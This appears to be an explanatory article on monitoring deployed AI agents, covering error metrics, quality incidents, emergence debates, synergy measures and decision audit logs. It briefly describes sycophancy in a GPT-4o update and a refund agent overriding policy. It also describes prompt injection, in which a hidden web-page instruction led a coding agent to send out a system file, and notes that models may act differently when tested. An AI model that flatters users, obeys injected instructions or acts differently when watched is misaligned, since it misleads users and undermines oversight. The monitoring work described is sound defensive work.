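# Detecting emergent behaviour in deployed AI systems: monitoring, decision audits and stress tests

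## What uptime monitoring measures and what it misses

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools to take actions such as running code, querying a database or sending messages. Companies now run agents in production, meaning with real users, data or systems. Monitoring means measuring a system while it runs. Engineers monitored software long before it contained AI models, mainly to learn whether a service was reachable, fast and free of errors. An agent can meet all three criteria and still show emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody specified and that testing its parts separately did not reveal.

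A deployed agent combines a model with written instructions, tools it may call and some memory of earlier exchanges. It may also receive tasks from other agents, and users can send it any input. A change in any of these can alter the behaviour of the whole system, even when the model stays the same.

A customer-service agent for an online shop will serve as the example from here on. It can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, queries the order database, compares the order with the refund policy in its instructions, calls the payment service and writes a reply. Suppose that it handles 20,000 conversations a day and that 2,000 of them end in a decision on a refund. (All figures for this shop are invented.)

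### Uptime, latency and error rate

Uptime is the share of a period during which a service is available. If T is the length of the period and D the time the service was down, then

uptime = (T − D) / T

An uptime target of 99.9% permits 8.76 hours of downtime in a year of 8,760 hours. Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request. Average latency can hide a minority of slow requests. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives the example of a web service with an average latency of 100 milliseconds in which 1% of requests take 5 seconds and account for half of the average. The error rate is the share of requests that fail.

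Engineers draw these figures from logs, metrics and traces. A log is a list of single events with their times, such as "14:02:07, payment service, refund accepted". A metric is a number computed over many events, such as refunds per minute. A trace is the linked record of all steps in one run of a system. Each step, or span, has a start, an end and a parent, the step that triggered it. The trace of the kettle conversation would hold one span for the whole exchange and, beneath it, spans for the database query, the model's work and the payment. If the reply was slow, an engineer can see which span took the most time.

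These tools are built on the assumption that a failure shows up as an error or a delay, which is true when a database refuses connections. But suppose the customer bought the kettle 70 days ago, the policy allows refunds for 30 days, and the agent pays anyway. The database answers, the payment service accepts a valid request, and the customer gets a courteous reply within three seconds, so every span ends in success. If the agent decides 4% of its refund cases this way, the shop pays 80 wrong refunds a day while uptime stays at 100% and the error rate does not change. Latency may even improve, since customers who get a refund have little reason to dispute the decision.

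Software engineers have long known about this gap. Google counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and says that only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system as a user would, can detect it. Such a test is easy to write for an ordinary web page because the engineer knows what the right page looks like. A refund decision has no stored right answer, so somebody has to judge whether it was correct given the order, the policy and whether the customer's story is true.

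Similar failures have been reported in real systems, though most of the reports are second-hand. Digital Today relays an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of an unnamed company's customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large US retailer whose bot, after a mistake in its instructions, sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. That is at least 50 messages a minute, which would look like a healthy service on a traffic graph. This story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so has an interest in telling it.

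### Degraded answers at Anthropic, August 2025

A better-documented case involves Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces weeks of worse answers to three bugs in the infrastructure around the models.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the system misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

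The other two bugs arrived with deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The other, a compiler fault, could drop the most probable token. Both bugs usually led to poor answers, which an uptime check does not detect because it looks for missing ones.

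Anthropic checked quality with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it released new versions to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after complaints increased. Its privacy rules then slowed the work because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The first entry in Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the routing error began. In the notice, the company thanks users for reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

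Averaging helps to explain the delay. If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers quality on those requests by d, average quality across all requests falls by s × d. If misrouting cut the rate of good answers on affected requests by 20 percentage points (an assumed figure), the average would have fallen by 0.16 points at first, when misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. The first drop would be too small to distinguish from noise in almost any evaluation.

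The service indicators did not necessarily all look normal throughout. The postmortem contains no figures for uptime, latency or error rate, and at least one ordinary incident fell in the same weeks. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), a copy of a company status notice, records a rise in errors on 27 August that lasted about two hours. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison calculates from another notice that the same model gave degraded answers to some requests for 56.5 hours that week. Two incidents prove little, but the difference in duration is what one would expect if errors set off an alarm and bad answers do not.

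A later case, involving an agent, is more directly linked to the usual indicators. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse while the underlying model service was unaffected. Two of them were meant to reduce latency. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. A team that watched only response times would have taken this change for a success. On 26 March the company shipped a feature that cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing recur on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short.

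Records of the agent's actions contained evidence of a change. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but it closely matches the symptoms she described. No error counter would register this shift, because reading a file and editing a file are both successful calls.

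### Six things to monitor

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a list of what needs monitoring besides uptime in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The list draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. The table gives the resulting categories and NIST's question for each, and adds a failure that the refund agent could show.

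| Category | NIST's question | Possible failure of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After a model update it starts to refund orders outside the 30-day limit |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | The order database times out and customers wait or get no answer |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Customers read a polite reply as a promise of money that the agent never sent |
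| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A customer hides commands in a complaint and obtains a refund for an order that never existed |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | It refuses a refund that consumer law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Over thousands of cases it turns down people who write in a second language more often than others |

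Uptime, latency and error rate belong to the operational row. The other five failures can all occur while those figures look excellent. The last is the hardest to detect because each refusal may look defensible by itself, and the pattern appears only when the refusals are examined together.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and emergent behaviour has no row of its own. Suppose the refund agent gives way to customers who complain three times, and word of this spreads online. The agent's departure from its policy falls under functionality, the customers' exploitation of it under security, and the way they have learned to write to the agent under human factors. If three teams each monitored one category, they could all see a small anomaly and miss the cause.

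NIST found that practitioners agree that monitoring after release is necessary, but validated methods, best practices and even common terms are still at an early stage. Participants said that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they lacked baselines (measured reference behaviour) and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. As with the refund agent, they also lacked reliable right answers to check outputs against. One participant did not know what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly.

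The list is evidence about what practitioners find difficult, and is best read as an indication of where measurement is missing. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and their literature review stopped in June 2025, so it predates much of the recent experience with agents.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing the agent thoroughly before customers use it catches many faults with little effort, but may not spare the shop much of this work, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model computes probabilities for the next token and then draws one at random, so the agent may refuse a refund on Monday and grant an identical request on Tuesday. If it gets one refund case in a thousand wrong, a test of 500 cases has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of showing no failures, yet the agent will make two such mistakes a day in production.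 After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 500 tests that is 0.6%, or 12 wrong decisions a day in this shop. More capable agents will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports on research that found agents' reliability improving more slowly than their capability.

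The 3/n rule is also valid only while production resembles the test, and that may change the day after release. Customers phrase questions in new ways, the shop rewrites its policy, and a courier changes the wording of its delivery messages. Digital Today mentions a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise the new holiday labels on its products and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units. The system would have passed a test that used last season's labels. Models can also recognise some tests as tests, as Rao and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

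Some faults appear only when particular components or changes are combined, and there are usually too many combinations to test. If ten parts of the refund agent's system each exist in two versions, they can combine in 1,024 ways. Tests missed two of the Claude Code faults of 2026 for this reason. The bug that kept clearing the agent's reasoning lay where three components met, and it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. It passed human and automated code review, unit tests (which check single pieces of code) and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to keep answers short caused no visible loss in several weeks of internal testing. The harm came from its combination with other changes to the instructions, and only a broader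 set of evaluations, run after the complaints, revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

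## What counts as emergent behaviour

Writers on AI use the word "emergent" in at least three senses. In research on training, it describes an ability that small models lack and larger ones have, such as adding three-digit numbers. In engineering, it describes behaviour that nobody specified in a deployed system as a whole, such as a refund agent that grants a refund to anyone who complains three times. In research on groups, it describes a pattern that no member shows alone, such as a shared preference for a word that each agent would rarely choose by itself.

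A monitor can detect system-level behaviour if the records are detailed enough, and group-level behaviour only if somebody combines the records of several agents. It cannot detect an ability that appears with scale, because a company runs only one or two versions of a model at a time and so cannot compare behaviour across a range of model sizes. At most, the monitor can detect a change when one version replaces another.

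### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

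In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from a quantity that improves smoothly. Suppose that a model's average loss per token, which is low when the model gives the right token a high probability, falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

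loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss(N)), which also rises smoothly. An exact-match test, however, gives a point only when every token of the answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^n

For an answer of ten tokens this gives the following values.

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match accuracy |
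|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

Per-token accuracy rises in even steps, while exact-match accuracy rises from 0.001 to 0.35, with about 70% of the increase in the last step. A small test exaggerates the effect. The smaller model, with a true accuracy of 0.001, will get every question wrong on about nine in ten tests of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability altogether. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming independence still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

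They then tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. When they added test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is either 1 or 0. They also produced a jump on purpose in a family of image-compressing networks. The networks improved smoothly, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

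Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that loss on six of their tasks was already improving in models that still scored near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that sudden abilities never occur.

Later work has found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at points during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer and by the Brier score, the squared error of their probabilities. Both measures showed a turning point once the loss on the training text fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the same Brier score, so the choice of metric cannot be the whole explanation.

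Chance in training can also make a capability appear to emerge suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, and the share of successes grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they see a leap when one model falls in the failure cluster and the next size up falls in the success cluster. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous error score.

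Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. The jump came at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. Copying attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the gain. These models are tiny by current standards, and the jumps occurred over training time within a run, but the experiment ties a sudden change in output to a change in the model's internal mechanism. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but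 not others, and that researchers still cannot say in general which jumps reflect a real internal change.

Size and family are poor guides to what a new version of a model can do. Zhao and colleagues found different abilities in models that shared size, data and settings. A company that buys its models would therefore have to run its own cases through the old and new versions and compare the results before switching.

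### Choosing production metrics

The same arithmetic applies to any pass/fail metric on a dashboard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which the reported pass rate is the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a pass mark τ. This rate can change sharply while the distribution of Z shifts smoothly.

Suppose the shop has another AI model score each of the refund agent's replies from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 70. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and their average falls by 4 points a week.

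| Week | Average score | Share of replies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 80 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 76 | 88.5% |
| 4 | 72 | 65.5% |

The average score was already declining in week 2, but an engineer who looked only at the pass rate would see an apparent collapse in week 4 and search that week's changes for the cause.

A metric that counts a case as correct only if every step succeeds is sensitive to small declines in a system that works well, but nearly useless for detecting them in one that works badly. If a refund case takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of cases come out right. A fall to 98% per step lowers that figure by nearly 9 percentage points. In a poor system where each step succeeds 55% of the time, the same one-point fall reduces the share of correct cases by only 0.04 points, which is too little to notice.

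Operators should keep recording outcomes alongside continuous scores, because a customer who gets the wrong refund is not helped by nine of the ten steps being correct. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discusses whether an ability that appears suddenly on a pass/fail measure but gradually on a finer one should still count as emergent. An operator can leave that question open by storing the outcome together with the underlying score or the result of each step, which shows when the change began. Both records should also be available for separate groups of cases. If foreign orders make up 5% of refund cases and their success rate drops from 95% to 35%, the overall rate falls by only 3 points.

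### Behaviour of a system and of a group

A well-known system-level case is the 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, which made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It initially judged that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

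OpenAI also tries promising models on a small number of users and compares ratings, preferences and usage. These ratings could hardly expose a model that had learned to please the people who give them. OpenAI's experts also talk to each new model, and Willison (2025) quotes the company describing these "vibe checks" as a way to catch what automated evaluations and user tests miss. Futurism reports that expert testers raised concerns about this model's behaviour and that OpenAI released it anyway. The conversations contained signs of the problem, which a monitor could have found if somebody had defined a measure of flattery.

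Group-level behaviour leaves less evidence in any single conversation. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list and are rewarded if the words match or penalised if they differ. After many rounds with changing partners, the whole group settles on one word, which can be one that an agent on its own is unlikely to pick. Each agent's log shows a sensible attempt to match its partner.

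Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, define emergent collective behaviour as behaviour that cannot be fully explained by analysing the agents or their environment in isolation. In their model, each agent updates its internal state from what it observes and from what the others send it, which in turn depends on every agent's current state. Because each agent both influences the others and is influenced by them, it is hard to trace a bad outcome back to its origin, even with complete logs.

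### Synergy and information decomposition

Information theory offers a way to state precisely that a pattern exists only in the combination of parts. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity Y is written H(Y) and measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

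Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

Suppose the shop adds a second agent, which sends replacements for broken goods. For each complaint, the refund agent issues a refund half the time and the new agent ships a replacement half the time, independently of each other. The customer should receive exactly one remedy. Whether this happens is the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal.

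| Refund paid | Replacement sent | Exactly one remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone looks at the logs, the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Those odds stay the same whether or not the refund agent's log shows a payment, so the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for the replacement agent. With both logs the outcome is certain, so together they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit. An auditor who read only one agent's log would therefore learn nothing about which customers the shop had treated wrongly, however many records the log contained.

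Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The information available from X₁ alone is the sum of the redundant part and X₁'s unique part, and likewise for X₂. In the example, both sums are 0. Since none of the parts can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be 0, and the whole bit is synergistic.

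Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Researchers call a group of agents emergent when it outperforms its members, or a model emergent when its abilities do not trace back to single components. Riedl and Rosas object that such claims are too informal to compare or dispute. They add that their notion of emergence, unlike the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues describe, does not depend on how one scores performance.

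That last claim is too strong. If the agents and their logs stay the same but the outcome changes from "exactly one remedy" to "compensated twice", which is true only when both agents acted, each log alone now carries 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, since a refund that was never paid rules out double compensation. Both logs together carry 0.81 bits. The amount of synergy therefore depends on which outcome the analyst studies, and Riedl and Rosas concede elsewhere that their theory does not determine which parts, outcome or timescale to choose.

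The amount of synergy also depends on how it is defined. For two sources there are three equations and four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one part independently. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual values. In the double-compensation case, redundancy is then 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas analyse the same logical structure with a different measure of synergy, the most information one can disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either input, and obtain 0.31 bits. Both values are positive, so the conclusion is the same here, but the first is about 60% larger.

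A larger difficulty for monitoring is that synergy does not show whether anyone specified the behaviour. A shop's own rule that pays a refund only if the item is broken and the order is recent has exactly the same structure as the double-compensation case. Unspecified behaviour can also lack synergy. Once the agents in the naming experiment have all settled on one word, any of them reveals the group's choice, so the information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas define emergence through the future states of the whole system, so an analyst would have to measure while the agents were still converging.

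The examples above used known probabilities, but an analyst working from real logs has to estimate them from counts. The number of parts in the decomposition grows so fast that a full calculation is impractical for six or more sources. There may also be too little data. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, joint states, and at 2,000 cases a day the shop would need more than 13 years to record that many cases.

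Analysts therefore use pairs of agents, which have only 25 joint states, and accept that they will miss patterns that need three or more agents. Even with pairs, small samples produce apparent synergy where none exists. A standard approximation for the upward error in mutual information between unrelated quantities is (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where a and b are the numbers of possible values and N is the number of cases. With 100 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, one agent with five actions would appear to carry 0.03 bits by chance, and a pair 0.17 bits. Most of this excess would be counted in the synergy term.

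Riedl and Rosas also give a score that is easier to compute for larger groups. It is the information that a group-level quantity, such as total refunds per hour, carries about its own future value, minus the information that each agent carries about that value. A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the calculation subtracts shared information once per agent. If total refunds carry 0.9 bits about the next hour and ten agents each carry the same 0.2 bits, the score is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1. Subtracting the shared information only once would give 0.7.

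Ordinary rhythms can also mislead, for instance when both agents react to the Monday rush. The usual remedy is to compare the result with logs shuffled to keep each agent's own rhythm but break the link between agents. Riedl has obtained positive scores in laboratory groups of ten agents, but a live service is a harder setting because its instructions and customers change while the data accumulate. Riedl and Rosas do not insist on the full calculation and present the decomposition partly as a vocabulary. It is already useful as a vocabulary, because anyone who uses it to report emergence has to name the parts, the outcome and the period.

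### A test in three questions

A team that has found something odd in its logs needs a quicker way to sort it. Three questions cover most cases.

1. Was the behaviour in the declared scope, the written statement of the tasks, tools, data and actions that the agent is authorised to use?
2. Did it occur in the baseline, the measured behaviour of the system in a reference period?
3. Does it disappear when the parts run separately?

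The third question is a rough experimental counterpart of synergy. Running a part alone shows whether it needs the others, which a calculation from logs can't do because logs show only that behaviours occur together. The table applies the test to four cases in the shop.

| Case | In the declared scope? | In the baseline? | Gone when parts run separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug: a date routine miscounts, and the agent refunds 70-day-old orders | No | No | No, the routine miscounts by itself |
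| Drift: after the holidays the agent refuses more refunds, as more customers miss the deadline | Yes | Yes, at a lower rate | No, the agent alone refuses the same cases |
| Misuse: a customer hides commands in a complaint and gets a refund for an invented order | No | No | No, the agent alone obeys the same text |
| Real novelty: the refund and replacement agents both compensate the same customers | Each action yes, the combination unstated | No | Yes |

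Novelty differs from the bug and the misuse in the first and last columns of the table. In the first, the scope gives no clear answer for novelty, and the last takes the most work to fill in. The table does not distinguish the bug from the misuse, so someone has to read the input and judge what the customer was trying to do.

The scope question is often the weakest. A scope lists what each agent may do but seldom mentions combinations, so double compensation can consist entirely of authorised actions. Claude Code's shift in early 2026 from studying code to editing it straight away also consisted of permitted steps. Behaviour outside the scope is a good reason to investigate, but behaviour within it may still be unintended.

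A baseline can miss rare events. If 30 days of records contain 60,000 refund decisions and the behaviour occurs in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.005% by the 3/n rule, or one case every ten days. The baseline may also include emergent behaviour that has been present since launch, which would then count as normal under the second question.

Separating the parts can be impossible or misleading. The shop could switch off its replacement agent for a day, but no customer of OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o with one change at a time. Because outputs vary at random, one run without the behaviour proves little, and showing with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without it. An agent run alone also receives different messages than it did in the group, so the team has to decide whether to replay the original ones. Agents built on the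 same model may also agree because they share a bias. If each gives the same answer alone, the group did not cause their agreement. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* argues that anyone studying such agents needs to separate the effect of a partner's arguments from what the model would have answered anyway.

Some cases belong in two rows. The Claude Code fault that kept clearing the agent's reasoning arose from the interaction of three components, so it counts as novelty under the third question, but the engineers who worked on it would call it a bug. An attack that works only because one agent trusts another's message also disappears when the agents run alone. In both cases the team has to fix the connection between the parts, since each part may pass its own tests.

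## What a record of an agent's decisions must contain, and when it can be trusted

A team can check scope, baseline and interaction only for behaviour it recorded. For an agent, the basic unit is the decision record, which covers one consequential choice and includes what the agent saw, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what followed. An audit trail is the ordered, tamper-evident collection of these records, from which someone who wasn't there can reconstruct events.

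The operator has to capture most of this while the agent runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and concluded that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that was not recorded at the time. If the shop asked its refund agent in September why it paid a customer in March, the agent would generate a new explanation, possibly with a newer model, rather than recall the decision.

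### Where, what and how to log

The survey compares 16 logging designs by where they capture events, what they keep and how they capture it. Run-level logging links all the steps of one task, such as the whole kettle conversation. Call-level logging records each use of a model or tool, such as the query to the order database. Message-level logging records what passes between agents or separate components, such as a note from the refund agent asking the replacement agent to take over.

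The contents fall into five kinds, and the survey defines them strictly.

- Context means the identities and changing states of the agents involved and the relations between them. A bare identification number is not enough.
- Inputs and results means the actual content, such as the arguments the agent sent to a tool and what came back. A status of "success" does not count.
- Runtime metadata covers times, token counts and cost.
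- Permissions means the access or limits that determine whether an action is allowed. The agent's name does not count.
- Reasoning means plans or justifications that the agent expressed while it worked. A prompt and an answer do not count by themselves.

A developer can capture all this through instrumentation, which means adding code to the agent or its framework that reports each step. The alternative is interception, where a separate program observes the traffic between the agent and its tools, the network or the operating system. Instrumentation has access to the agent's plans and internal state but depends on the framework it was written for. Interception also covers activity that the framework does not report, but someone has to work out which agent and task each event belongs to.

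Existing designs record single model and tool calls well, but they most often omit permissions, stated reasoning and the links between agents. Wang and colleagues explain that inputs, outputs and times can be read directly from a running system, whereas a permission or a reason has to be deliberately exposed and attached to the right action. When both agents record an exchange, the two entries must also be linked. In the shop, the auditor can find customers who received both a refund and a replacement only if both agents log the same case number. The survey found few designs that combine instrumentation with interception.

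### One disputed refund, field by field

In an invented example, a customer asks on 3 March 2026 for a refund on a broken kettle, and the agent refunds 45 euros. The finance department objects that the order was 70 days old and the limit is 30 days, while the customer complains that no money has arrived. The table gives the full decision record and, for each field, the audit question that nobody could answer without it.

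| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and time | Decision 48213, case 7719, step 6 of 8, 3 March 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Which messages, steps and actions of other agents belong to this case? |
| Origin | Customer's message in step 1, no other agent involved | Who or what set the decision in motion? |
| Model version | The version requested, the version that answered, and its settings | Did a model update change how the agent decides? |
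| Prompt version | Instructions no. 41, refund policy no. 12 (30-day limit) | Which rules had the shop given the agent? |
| Inputs | Customer's message; order record with "purchased 23 December" and "last updated 20 February" | Was the decision reasonable given what the agent could see? |
| Authority | Declared scope: refunds up to 100 euros on orders up to 30 days old. Payment credential: any refund up to 100 euros | Was the agent allowed to do this, and did anything enforce the limit? |
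| Alternatives | Refuse, send a new kettle, pass the case to an employee | Was a safer course open to the agent? |
| Stated reasoning | "Order dated 20 February, within 30 days" | What grounds did the agent give at the time? |
| Action | Refund of 45 euros on order 5530 to the original card | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Reply | Payment service: accepted, reference R-9017 | Did the receiving system take the request, and under what number? |
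| Observed effect | 5 March: the bank returned the money because the card was closed | Did the customer get the money? |

Both complaints are justified. The agent seems to have read the date of the last update as the date of purchase, and the customer's bank sent the payment back. Without the recorded inputs, the finance department would see only that the agent had broken a rule, and might rewrite an instruction that was already clear. The better fix is to remove the misleading date from the order record.

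The authority field has two parts because written permission and technical permission can differ. Here the agent's payment credential was broader than its declared scope, so the payment service did not block the payment. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, list the misuse of delegated credentials and actions under a wrong identity among the security failures of agents. An entry that contains only "refund-agent paid 45 euros" cannot reveal either. They also warn that a completed task is not necessarily successful, so the effect needs its own field. Here the effect became known two days after the decision, so the software should append it as a new, linked entry and leave the original unchanged.

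The alternatives field should list the options the system offered the agent, taken from the agent's tools and instructions. Options the agent mentions in its reasoning belong in the reasoning field, because the agent may mention an option that did not exist or overlook one that did.

Nobody has established the smallest sufficient set of fields. Wang, Sun and colleagues propose withholding one type of record at a time and checking which analyses fail, but list this as future research. The right-hand column of the table gives the results of the same exercise done by reasoning alone. The smallest set also depends on the record's purpose. An engineer looking for slow tool calls could do without half of these fields.

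### AgentTrace and AgentSight

AgentTrace and AgentSight illustrate what each way of capturing records can supply. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps the agent's own functions. Whenever the agent calls one, the wrapper writes a start event, and then either a completion event with the duration or an error event. These events form the "operational surface". A "cognitive surface" holds plans and reasoning that the package finds in the model's output, and a "contextual surface" holds calls to databases, files and web services. Every event has an identifier, a time, the agent's name, its surface, and its trace and span numbers, so an auditor can link events across the three surfaces.

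For the disputed refund, AgentTrace would preserve the order of steps and the agent's stated reason. But it stores summaries of arguments and results, which might omit the "last updated" date that explains the mistake. Its published schema also has no field for permissions, so the shop would have to add one.

AlSayyad and colleagues also designed the package so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for a program that answers questions about opening hours, but with payments it means that money can leave the shop without a record. For a few consequential actions such as payments, an operator may prefer that the agent act only after the log has confirmed the entry, although a fault in the logging service would then delay refunds.

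*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent from outside the agent, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It captures the agent's exchanges with its model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It also records system events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. It links the two streams using three clues: which process started which, whether an event follows a model's reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the event. A second AI model then checks the combined trace for signs of trouble.

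In one test, a programming agent followed a link in a project's documentation to a page with a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model judged that the agent's actions did not fit its task. The test covered only one attack and did not measure how often the tool would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

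Zheng and colleagues claim that the three clues definitively establish which reply caused which action, but this is doubtful for a busy service. If each of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations involves ten tool calls, the agent makes about 2.3 calls a second. A half-second window then contains, on average, about one call from another conversation. Where one process serves many customers, the first clue does not separate their calls either, which leaves only matching content.

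The AgentSight paper measured how much the tool added to running time by running each task three times with it and three times without it. The tests used version 1.0.62 of Claude Code with a Claude 4 model, on a server with Ubuntu 22.04.

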